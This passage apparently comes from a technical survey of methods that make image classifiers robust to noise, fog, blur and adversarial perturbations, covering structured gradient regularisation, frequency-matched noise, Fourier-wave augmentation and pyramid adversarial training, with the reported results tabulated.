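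*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits Christopher Bishop with showing in 1995 that training on slightly noisy inputs is approximately the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty added to the objective. Bishop's best-known case is independent noise, and SGR extends the idea to correlated noise.

### The derivation

Let $p_y(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$, so that the loss is $L(x)=-\log p_y(x)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small noise pattern $\xi$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

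$$L(x+\xi)\approx L(x)+g^\top\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi .$$

Now average over the noise. If it has mean zero, the middle term disappears. The average of $\xi_i\xi_j$ is the covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$, so the last term becomes a sum over pairs of pixels:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\xi)\approx L(x)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma).$$

Computing $H$ for a large network is expensive, but because the loss is a logarithm, it splits into two parts:

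$$H = g g^\top-\frac{\nabla^2 p_y}{p_y}.$$

The first part needs only the gradient. Roth and colleagues drop the second, on the grounds that it averages to zero for an ideal classifier, one whose probabilities are the true ones. For such a classifier, label $y$ occurs with probability $p_y(x)$ at image $x$, so the average of the second part over labels is

$$\sum_y p_y\,\frac{\nabla^2 p_y}{p_y}=\nabla^2\sum_y p_y=\nabla^2 1=0 .$$

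What remains is the SGR objective, with a strength $\lambda$ to tune:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(x)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,g^\top\Sigma\,g\Big].$$

The weak point is the assumption of an ideal classifier. If there are two classes, the network's score is linear in the pixel values, and it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the penalty captures only about 1% of the second-order rise in loss. When the probabilities are accurate, one in a hundred such images has the other label, and on that image the penalty is about 99 times the actual rise, so the average is correct. But a network that has fitted all its training labels has no such images to offset the shortfall, so the penalty understates how much noise raises the loss.

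A later derivation in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which studies networks that decode speech from brain recordings, drops less. It omits only the term containing the curvature of the network's scores, which are its outputs before conversion to probabilities. This term is small if the scores are close to linear along the directions of the noise, or if the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is close to zero. In the two-class example the term is zero because the scores are exactly linear.

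### Two pixels

The effect of $\Sigma$ is easiest to see with two neighbouring pixels whose noise has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The quadratic form in the penalty is

$$g^\top\Sigma\,g=g_1^2+g_2^2+2(0.9)\,g_1g_2 .$$

A network with gradient $(1,1)$ reacts when both pixels brighten together. One with gradient $(1,-1)$ reacts to the difference between them.

| Gradient | Correlation 0.9 | Independent noise |
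|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 2 |

With independent noise, the penalty is the same for both gradients and only discourages large ones. With correlated noise, the penalty on sensitivity to shared brightness is 19 times the penalty on sensitivity to the difference between the pixels. Training therefore makes the network less sensitive to changes that brighten or darken a whole patch, but barely penalises sensitivity to fine contrasts. Norm-bounded adversarial training penalises both gradients equally. If each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\varepsilon(|g_1|+|g_2|)$, which is $2\varepsilon$ for either gradient.

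In a whole image, if the covariance between pixels depends only on the distance between them, multiplying the gradient by $\Sigma$ blurs it. The penalty is large when much of the gradient remains after blurring. Equivalently, the penalty weights each spatial frequency in the gradient by the noise's power at that frequency.

This should help against fog, which adds slowly varying brightness, as long as fog's loss of contrast isn't the main problem. It could make blur more harmful, because blur removes the fine contrasts that the network would rely on more.

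The penalty also leaves out changes in the network's scores that don't affect its class probabilities. Roth and colleagues rewrite the penalty in terms of the score for each class, and show that it depends on the difference between the gradient of the correct class's score and the probability-weighted average of the gradients for all classes. If brightening a patch raises every score equally, the probabilities don't change and the penalty is zero.

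### Estimating the covariance during training

Someone has to choose $\Sigma$. Roth and colleagues estimate it from adversarial perturbations while the network trains. For each batch of $m$ images, they compute a perturbation $\xi^{(k)}$ for every image, average the products of its pixel values, and update a running estimate:

$$\hat\Sigma_t=(1-\beta)\,\hat\Sigma_{t-1}+\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \xi^{(k)}\xi^{(k)\top},\qquad \beta=0.1 .$$

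With this $\beta$, about half the weight falls on the latest seven batches, so the estimate follows the network as it changes. They then rescale $\hat\Sigma_t$ so that its average variance equals that of the training images, which makes $\lambda$ a noise-to-signal ratio. Finally, they compute the loss and the penalty on the clean images and update the network's parameters to reduce the sum of the two.

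Roth and colleagues avoid storing the nine million entries of the full matrix by treating covariance as a function of distance, rounded to a whole number of pixels. The largest distance in a 32-by-32 picture is about 44 pixels, so 45 numbers describe the covariance within one colour channel. A separate list for each of the six pairings of colour channels would bring the total to only 270. They saw no loss of performance from this shortcut.

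The perturbations can come from projected gradient descent or the single-step attack, but the loss gradients, or just their signs, worked almost as well. Using the gradients saves computation because the penalty needs them anyway and no attack has to be run. Roth and colleagues describe the extra computation as very small, but later timings suggest it is larger, at least for large networks, because updating the parameters requires differentiating the gradient itself. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) timed an unstructured gradient penalty on an ImageNet network. A batch took 1.85 seconds, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training and 2.94 for adversarial training with a three-step attack.

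### What the covariance of attacks looks like

Roth and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 50 epochs and computed perturbations for every test image with three attacks: projected gradient descent, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. All three attacks produced perturbations in which nearby pixels were correlated. The correlation faded within a short distance, much faster than in the images themselves. Projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method had almost identical covariance matrices.

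Norm-bounded perturbations therefore have spatial structure, even though the norm bound imposes none. On CIFAR-10, they differ from fog-like noise in how far their spatial correlations extend. Roth and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks rely too much on short-range patterns and too little on large-scale ones.

That conclusion may not extend to larger photographs. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which spatial frequencies attacks exploit. Attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks used mostly high frequencies, but attacks on networks trained on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet, used lower to middle frequencies. Adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 perturbations towards lower frequencies, so the covariance also depends on how the network was trained.

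Image size doesn't fully explain the difference. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered perturbations before applying them. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) found a more uniform pattern across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with perturbations mostly in the finer part of the low-frequency range. But its measure compares the perturbed and clean images within each frequency band, so the result depends partly on how much of the image is in that band.

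For SGR, this means that a covariance estimated from attacks on CIFAR-10 can't simply carry over to ImageNet. The running estimate would adapt to a new dataset, but it tracks the network's weaknesses under attack, which don't necessarily resemble snow or fog.

### The test with long-range noise

Roth and colleagues also tested whether a structured penalty protects against noise with long-range correlation. They used Gaussian noise with covariance $\exp(-r/\zeta)$ within each colour channel and half that between channels. They set the decay length $\zeta$ to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, where 16 is half the width of a CIFAR-10 image. They perturbed each test image 100 times and counted it as correct only if the network classified all 100 versions correctly. This test is harsher than ImageNet-C, which averages over random corruptions, but the noise is still not fitted to the image.

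They compared SGR with an unstructured penalty, which uses the same formula with independent noise and so penalises only the length of the gradient. At a fixed noise strength of 0.3, SGR was more accurate at every decay length tested. Its accuracy was more than 25% higher at the longest decay lengths, and the advantage shrank as the decay length approached zero.

An exponential covariance is an arbitrary choice, so they repeated the experiment with noise that had the covariance of the CIFAR-10 training images, again at strength 0.3. They report these accuracies:

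| Training | Accuracy under noise with the images' covariance (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5 |
| Unstructured penalty | 48.7 |
| Training on correlated noise | 57.9 |
| SGR | 65.8 |

The unstructured penalty gained 2.2 points over ordinary training, while SGR gained 19.3. Correlation makes a far larger difference in this test than anything in the ANT experiments. The row for training on correlated noise also provides the kind of baseline that the ANT experiments lacked, with a fixed distribution and no adversary, but this test measures robustness to smooth noise, not to weather or blur.

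SGR beats training on noise, which is surprising because its penalty approximates that training. One possible reason is that Roth and colleagues tuned the strength of both penalties, at $\zeta=8$, but mention no tuning for the noise training. Another is that noise training lowers the average loss over random draws, whereas the test counts the worst of 100.

The best strength for SGR was $\lambda=5$. If the covariance is scaled as usual, this corresponds to noise with five times the variance of the images, which is far too strong for a second-order expansion to describe. At that strength, SGR is better understood as a tuned penalty on sensitivity to smooth changes than as an estimate of the effect of noise.

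The result also depends on which covariance the penalty used. The paper doesn't state this directly, but it attributes SGR's shrinking advantage at short decay lengths to the synthetic covariance matrix approaching the identity matrix. That explanation makes sense only if SGR's penalty used the covariance of the test noise, which would give it information that the unstructured penalty lacked. The experiment would then show that a penalty can protect against noise whose covariance is known in advance, but would provide little evidence about a covariance learned from attacks.

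A covariance with short-range correlation could still help somewhat against long-range noise. Any positive correlation between neighbouring pixels increases the penalty on smooth gradients and reduces it on jagged ones. In a long row of pixels with exponential covariance, a decay length of 1 penalises the smoothest gradient about 4.7 times as heavily as the most jagged one. A decay length of 16 raises that ratio to about 1,000. The short-range penalty therefore also discourages smooth gradients, but much more weakly. Roth and colleagues report no experiment that clearly isolates its effect on long-range noise.

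The match between the noise and the image change also matters when the noise is inside the network. Preble and colleagues shaped such noise by the covariance of one natural image change, and it mostly didn't help with other changes.

### Accuracy under ordinary attacks

Against ordinary attacks, the structure of the penalty makes little difference. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 4/255, with an attack fitted to each network (in percent):

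| Training | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 32.4 | 17.0 |
| Unstructured penalty | 80.3 | 52.2 | 46.7 |
| SGR, covariance from loss gradients | 80.2 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| SGR, covariance from projected gradient descent | 81.5 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 62.7 | 57.8 |

Both penalties recover much of the accuracy that ordinary training loses, but adversarial training does about ten points better and loses no more clean accuracy. SGR and the unstructured penalty differ by at most 1.5 points. Roth and colleagues expected a small difference because the attacks have only short-range correlation, so $\Sigma$ is not far from the covariance of independent noise.

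The penalties fail against larger perturbations. At 8/255, a version of SGR weak enough to keep clean accuracy at 84.2% scored 10.0% under projected gradient descent, no better than the ordinary network's 11.2%. On MNIST digits, doubling the perturbation limit from 32/255 to 64/255 cut the accuracy of one SGR network from 86.9% to 2.4%. Accuracy with adversarial training, which was repeated for each limit, fell from 98.2% to 62.6%.

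SGR did much better against perturbations computed on a different network. At 8/255, it kept 74.3% accuracy on perturbations made for the ordinary network, close to adversarial training's 76.2%. The unstructured penalty kept 75.0%, so correlation did not improve accuracy here either.

This weakness is built into the method, because the penalty controls the gradient only at the training images. A network can satisfy it with a loss that is flat around each image and rises steeply further away. Corruptions usually move an image well outside the flat region. Severe fog moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of about 10, whereas changing every value by 8/255 moves it by only 1.7.

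### Later versions of the penalty

Roth and colleagues published before ImageNet-C existed, and tested their method only on small images with a network of modest accuracy. Later work has improved gradient penalties considerably but has tested them mainly against adversarial attacks, so there is still no good evidence on whether a structured penalty helps with natural corruptions.

Scale no longer seems to be the obstacle to penalising the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on full ImageNet with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, the unstructured penalty that corresponds to a limit on the largest pixel change. Under a strong set of attacks at 4/255, the network's accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 77.8%, slightly above adversarial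 training's 77.2% but well below ordinary training's 84.2%. It fell further behind adversarial training as the perturbation grew, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect of a penalty that acts only at the clean image.

They trace the poor results of earlier gradient penalties largely to the activation function, the nonlinear step that follows each layer. The common choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, so the network's gradient jumps as the image changes. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty scored 6.8% under attack. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised this to 30.0%, while adversarial training gained only a point from the same change. Roth and colleagues used ReLU, so their results may understate what SGR could do.

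The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the network to concentrate its gradient on the edges in each image, without penalising the gradient's length. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under attack. This supports SGR's premise that some sensitivities are more harmful than others, but not its choice of which to suppress.

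Lin, Dukler and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization*, made nearly the opposite choice. They measure the distance between two images by how far brightness has to move across the picture to turn one into the other, so shifting an object by a pixel counts as a small change. The matching noise moves brightness between neighbouring pixels, and its covariance matrix depends on the image. With $g$ now the gradient of the network's output, the penalty is

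$$\sum_{(i,j)}\omega_{ij}\,b_{ij}\,(g_i-g_j)^2,$$

where the sum runs over nearby pairs of pixels, $\omega_{ij}$ is a fixed weight, and $b_{ij}$ grows with the brightness of the two pixels. In the two-pixel example, the gradient $(1,1)$ now costs nothing and $(1,-1)$ costs the most. When one pixel gains the brightness that its neighbour loses, their noise is negatively correlated.

This penalty also beat an unstructured one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under an iterated attack at 8/255 was 67.9% with this penalty, 59.9% with the unstructured penalty and 9.9% with ordinary training. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher. When Lin and colleagues slid test images sideways, the predicted label changed an average of 6.5 times per sequence with this penalty, 7.9 times with the unstructured penalty and 10.0 times with ordinary training.

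The two penalties have nearly opposite structures, and each has helped against the kind of change it was built for. Blur spreads brightness to neighbouring pixels and leaves the total roughly unchanged, so it is closer to noise with Lin and colleagues' covariance than to positively correlated noise. An even haze brightens all pixels together. Lin and colleagues' penalty gives no weight to sensitivity to this change, while SGR with long-range correlation penalises it most.

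## Training on low-frequency noise and wave patterns

Roth and colleagues' penalty made a network more robust to smooth noise, but they did not test it on fog, which also varies smoothly across the picture. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same spatial frequencies as simulated fog, and its average accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 75.5%. Training on ANT3x3's noise, which varies over much shorter distances, had done no worse on fog than training on independent noise.

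### Mapping a network's errors by frequency

Yin and colleagues began by measuring which frequencies different networks are sensitive to. Let $U_{ij}$ be a single wave pattern the size of the image, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, where the indices $i$ and $j$ fix the wave's spacing and direction. They add one such wave at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde x = x + r\,v\,U_{ij}.$$

Here $v$ is the length of the perturbation, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, drawn separately for each colour channel. A Fourier heat map plots the error rate for each wave as one point, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

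On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 4, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. Gaussian noise training and norm-bounded adversarial training both made networks far more robust to high-frequency waves, but slightly less robust than the ordinary network to the lowest-frequency ones. Gaussian noise training had the same effect on ImageNet. The loss of robustness at low frequencies looks small on the maps, so Yin and colleagues also tested random noise of length 8 confined to a narrow band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the Gaussian-trained or the adversarially trained network.

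Their explanation is that noise and adversarial perturbations spoil fine detail, so training on them leads a network to rely more on the coarse content of the picture. A corruption that changes the coarse content then does more damage. Ford and colleagues had already measured this damage at each severity of CIFAR-10-C (accuracy in percent):

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 |
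|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Contrast, strongest | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| Fog, mildest | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Fog, strongest | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |

At the strongest contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%, and Gaussian noise training lowered it to 19.36%. The accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet networks similarly fell sharply in fog.

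On ImageNet, the drop in fog accuracy also depends on how the test images are stored. When Ford and colleagues applied the strongest fog directly to the images, Gaussian noise training reduced an Inception v3's accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the published benchmark files, which are JPEG-compressed, accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 40.3% in the strongest fog and rose from 61.3% to 62.9% in the mildest. Compression adds faint artefacts that hurt the ordinary network more than the noise-trained one, so results on the published files understate how much noise training reduces accuracy in fog.

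### Training on fog-like noise

If noise training protects the frequencies that the noise contains, low-frequency noise should protect against fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how strongly each wave appears, on average, in the change that fog makes to an image (the foggy image minus the clean one). They then built "fog noise" by adding up all the waves with random strengths:

$$\delta=\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,U_{ij},\qquad n_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{ij}^2),$$

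and chose each $\sigma_{ij}$ so that the wave is typically as strong as it is in fog. Slow waves dominate the sum, so pixels far apart brighten and darken together. Of all the training noises tested so far, this one is the closest to fog by the measure that the simple hypothesis uses.

The network trained on it was less accurate at every severity of fog (accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10-C):

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
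|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog noise training | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Yin and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on clean images, so part of the loss may be a general drop in accuracy. But the gap grows from 5 points in the mildest fog to 28 in the thickest, which a general drop would not produce. Training on fog noise made the network more robust to individual slow waves, as its heat map shows, but this robustness to smooth additive noise did not carry over to fog. In the same study, training on Gaussian noise, which does not resemble fog, reached 71.9% on fog, only 3.6 points less than training on fog noise.

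Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much of the picture, but not low ones, because photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. In their filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) give a related reason for this asymmetry in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*: random changes to the low frequencies destroy the statistics of natural images.

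Fog noise also misses the loss of contrast that the fog program in YAMLE causes. Write $P$ for the cloud pattern that the program adds, $c$ for the pattern's strength and $a<1$ for the factor by which the program then shrinks the brightness range. Ignoring clipping, the foggy image is $a(x+cP)$, so the change is

$$a(x+cP)-x \;=\; acP-(1-a)\,x .$$

The second term is a faint negative of the photograph. The measurements used to create fog noise therefore included its frequencies, but the random draws removed its connection to the image.

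Suppose that $a=0.4$ and that one wave has strength 1 in a photograph, at a frequency where the cloud is weak. Fog reduces the wave's strength to 0.4 but leaves it in the same place. Fog noise of matching power instead adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.6. On average the wave keeps its strength, but about one time in twenty it changes sign, which swaps its light and dark areas. A network can compensate for faint contrast by amplifying it, but it cannot recover a wave that noise has overwritten. Training on fog noise therefore doesn't teach the network to amplify faint waves, and it teaches the network to rely less on low-frequency ones. This explanation fits the result, but Yin and colleagues did not test the cloud pattern and the loss of contrast separately.

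### Training on contrast changes

Saikia and colleagues tried a different low-frequency change, randomly altering the contrast of the training images. A contrast change also adds or subtracts a copy of the picture, so it resembles the part of fog that fog noise misses. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had been trained with AugMix on ImageNet-100 for 15 epochs of fine-tuning. Accuracy improved on fog, frost, brightness changes and some noise corruptions, stayed the same on clean images, and fell on blur.

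This result shows that low-frequency training can help with fog when the training change keeps the picture's structure. The role of contrast is less certain in light of results from Yin and colleagues, who trained networks on 12 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, including contrast but not fog. Accuracy on fog was 90.6%, hardly better than the 90.0% from ordinary training, although contrast was only one of the 12 corruptions. AutoAugment, a set of image edits that an algorithm had selected for clean accuracy, reached 94.6% on fog even without its contrast and brightness edits.

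Since contrast training hurt on blur, Saikia and colleagues combined two networks by averaging their predictions. They fine-tuned one on contrast changes and the other on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. The second network also had a penalty on the total variation of its first-layer outputs. For an output map $h$, this is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values:

$$\sum_{i,j}|h_{i,j+1}-h_{i,j}|+|h_{i+1,j}-h_{i,j}| .$$

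The penalty discourages the first layer from reacting erratically to fine texture. By itself it improved accuracy on all the high-frequency corruptions and lowered it on fog, contrast and brightness, the same trade-off as in noise training but without any noise. The table converts their ImageNet-100 errors to accuracies (in percent):

| Training, all with AugMix | Clean images | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
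| One network, no fine-tuning | 88.2 | 59.1 |
| One network, contrast | 88.2 | 60.9 |
| One network, noise and blur | 86.8 | 67.5 |
| One network, noise and blur, with penalty | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| Two networks, both trained on noise, blur and contrast | 89.0 | 71.0 |
| Two specialised networks, no penalty | 88.6 | 71.6 |
| Two specialised networks, with penalty | 88.3 | 74.1 |

Splitting the training by frequency gains only 0.6 points over training both networks on everything, and the penalty adds another 2.5. The scores overstate the method's robustness to unseen corruptions, because its training includes Gaussian noise and contrast changes, which are both test corruptions, and Gaussian blur, which resembles the test's defocus blur.

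On full ImageNet, where both networks also trained on a further set of distorted images, the specialised pair had an mCE of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for two networks without the specialised training. Leaving out contrast and the three noise corruptions shrinks the gap from 4.0 to about 2.4 points. On fog, both pairs made 53% as many errors as AlexNet.

The result for fog was slightly better on photographs of real weather. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on images of road users in clear weather and tested them on DAWN, which contains 1,000 traffic images taken in severe weather. In fog, the specialised pair classified 82.3% of objects correctly, against 81.0% for the other pair. In snow, the figures were 89.4% and 86.5%. When the networks had to locate the objects as well as classify them, the specialised pair's average precision was slightly lower in fog (24.9 against 25.4)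 and much higher in snow (33.4 against 24.2).

### Adding random waves to the training images

The heat maps use waves to test a network, but waves can also serve as training noise. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, propose this under the name auxiliary Fourier-basis augmentation (AFA). For each colour channel of a training image, the method draws a frequency $f$ uniformly between 1 and the image width, and a direction $\omega$ between 0 and 180 degrees. At position $(u,v)$ the wave is

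$$A_{f,\omega}(u,v)=R\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f\,(u\cos\omega+v\sin\omega-\pi/4)\big),$$

where $R$ scales it to a Euclidean length of 1. The method then multiplies the wave by a random strength from an exponential distribution, adds it to the channel and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Weak waves are the most common, but strong ones occur now and then. The result looks like a photograph behind a coloured grating. An average strength between 10 and 15 worked best, though the exact value made little difference. On a 224-by-224 channel, a wave of strength 10 changes a typical pixel by about 11 levels out of 255.

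Each image gets a regular wave pattern, but over many images the waves act as noise with more low-frequency content than independent noise. If $f$ counts the cycles across a 224-pixel image, roughly 4% of the waves have ten cycles or fewer, while independent noise has about 0.6% of its power in that range. AFA covers the whole frequency range, however, so it tests broad frequency coverage rather than noise matched to fog.

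Vaish and colleagues call the waved images adversarial because they look unnatural and disturb a network much as an attack does, although no algorithm searches for the most harmful wave. When they passed waved images through an ordinary ResNet-50 and plotted its internal features, the points were spread out like those from projected gradient descent, and unlike those from ordinary image edits. Random waves can do serious harm. Yin and colleagues had found single waves of length 24 that cut accuracy on ImageNet below 10% while leaving the pictures recognisable.

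Training on such images can disrupt batch normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch. Waved images have different averages from normal ones, so mixing the two gives statistics that suit neither. AFA therefore has a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers for the waved images, while the two kinds of image share all the other weights. The training loss is the average of the ordinary loss on each kind:

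$$\tfrac12\big[L(\theta,x,y)+L(\theta,x^{a},y)\big],$$

where $x^a$ is the waved image. After training, only the main normalisation layers remain in use.

Training on waves works considerably better with the auxiliary path's separate layers than without them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 73.7% accuracy on corrupted images. Training on waves raised this to 83.3% without the auxiliary path and 88.2% with it. Accuracy on clean images was 92.4% without the path and 94.7% with it. On ImageNet the gains were much smaller, from 32.9% to 33.3% without the path and 35.9% with it.

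The larger ImageNet networks gained more. The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet-C-bar is a set of ten corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and PRIME is another method that applies random image edits. CCT is a small transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image.

| Network and training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
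|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.6 | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| ResNet-50, AFA | 76.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| ResNet-50, PRIME | 72.1 | 49.2 | 46.4 |
| ResNet-50, PRIME and AFA | 74.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| CCT, ordinary | 76.4 | 43.9 | 50.3 |
| CCT, AFA | 76.9 | 51.9 | 58.5 |

The gains on ImageNet-C-bar are as large as those on ImageNet-C, but they are weaker evidence of general robustness than their size suggests, because two of the benchmark's ten corruptions resemble AFA's own training noise. One is a single-frequency wave and the other is a pattern of concentric sine waves. Vaish and colleagues report the clearest improvements on these two and on noise corruptions such as Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. They plot the results for each corruption but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy improved on the others. On a third benchmark, whose corruptions take account of the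 scene's three-dimensional shape, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 46.2%.

Vaish and colleagues also don't compare AFA with tuned Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from the same starting point to 49.4% by training it with Gaussian noise. Their network trained on a test corruption and started from pretrained weights, so the comparison is uneven, but it doesn't suggest that waves are a better choice than independent noise.

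AFA is described as adversarial, but it needs only about twice the computation of ordinary training and 1.6 times the memory. AugMax, which searches for the most harmful mixture of image edits, needs eight times the computation, and its search gave almost no improvement over AFA's random waves. With the same loss function and a ResNet-18, AFA scored 36.8% on ImageNet-C and AugMax 36.5%, while AugMax was ahead by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10-C.

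### Blur and noise inside a vision transformer

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, study how training on one type of corruption changes a network internally. The images they call "adversarial" are blurred or noisy, with no adversary involved. They fine-tuned separate copies of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, on 10,000 images with one of three levels of Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise.

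Training on blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% at three increasing levels of training blur. Stronger noise in training likewise raised accuracy on noisy images. But training on one corruption barely changed accuracy on the other, and neither kind of training changed accuracy on clean images.

Gao and colleagues applied the final classification step to the output of each earlier layer to see how the networks reached their answers. After fine-tuning, the correct label appeared at an earlier layer than before, especially for blurred images. Blur training also made the spread of the networks' attention over a blurred image more like its spread over the clean one, while noise training changed attention less.

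They then trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning barely increased the similarity between the features of blurred and clean images, which suggests that the network had not learned to represent a blurred image like a clean one. It seems instead to have learned to make better use of roughly the same features, which may be why the benefit was limited to the corruption it had trained on.

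Whether mismatched frequencies can explain the lack of transfer between blur and noise depends on how a corruption's frequency is defined. Gao and colleagues describe blur as a low-frequency corruption and noise as a high-frequency one, which fits that explanation. Yin and colleagues and Saikia and colleagues classify a corruption by the change it makes to the image. By that definition, blur and noise both act largely on high frequencies, so training on one should have helped with the other if frequency content determined what transfers.

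The experiment can't rule out some transfer, because the training was brief and each test had only 1,000 images, which left an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. Rusak and colleagues' stronger and much longer noise training did help ResNet-50 with defocus blur. Still, matching a corruption's frequency content is not enough to make a network robust to it, because the power at each frequency doesn't show whether a corruption removes real detail, as blur does, or adds false detail, as noise does. It also doesn't distinguish fog, which fades the picture, from fog noise, which overwrites it.

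## Adversarial perturbations at several scales and from image-to-image networks

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) developed pyramid adversarial training for vision transformers in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*. The adversary can shift whole 32-pixel tiles of an image at once, about ten times the reach of ANT3x3's noise. The method lowered ViT-B/16's mCE on ImageNet-C from 52.5 to 45.0, while adversarial training with ordinary pixel perturbations lowered it to 47.7. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from ordinary adversarial training, and one third from adding the tiles.

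### How the pyramid perturbation works

As in norm-bounded training, the adversary fits a separate perturbation to each image. The perturbation is a weighted sum of patterns at several scales:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\sum_{s} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta_s)\Big).$$

At scale $s$, all the pixels in each $s$-by-$s$ tile share one value of $\delta_s$. The inner clip keeps that value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 6/255$, and the multiplier $m_s$ then enlarges it. The outer clip keeps the image within the valid range. For one colour channel of a 224-pixel image, the standard settings are:

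| Tile side (pixels) | Free values | Multiplier | Largest change (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 20 | 120 |
| 16 | 14 × 14 = 196 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 224 × 224 = 50,176 | 1 | 6 |

The adversary sets only 49 values, one for each 32×32-pixel tile, so it cannot erase the object or draw a different one, as it could if it changed every pixel separately by 120 levels. All pixels in a tile brighten or darken by the same amount, so the edges and textures inside the tile survive unless some pixels reach black or white. Herrmann and colleagues compare this to a brightness change, which is large in Euclidean distance but leaves the object recognisable.

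The search uses five steps of projected gradient descent to push the network's prediction towards a random wrong label. It targets a wrong label because, when the search instead raised the loss on the correct label, the network learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation. Training then minimises the loss on the clean image plus a weighted loss on the perturbed one.

### Separating the tiles from the search

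Unlike the ANT experiments, the study compares random and adversarial versions of both the pixel and the pyramid perturbations. All five networks are ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet with the same random image edits. The last three columns cover objects in unusual contexts (ImageNet-A), artistic renditions, and sketches. All figures except mCE are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | Renditions | Sketches |
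|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| Random pixels | 79.7 | 52.8 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| Random pyramid | 80.1 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial pixels | 80.4 | 47.7 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial pyramid | 81.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 | 47.7 | 36.8 |

Tiles lowered mCE by 2.7 points when an adversary chose their values, but random tiles did not improve it. Adding the tiles accounted for more than half of the pyramid's gain over ordinary training on clean images and ImageNet-A, while pixel-level adversarial training accounted for most of the gain on renditions and sketches.

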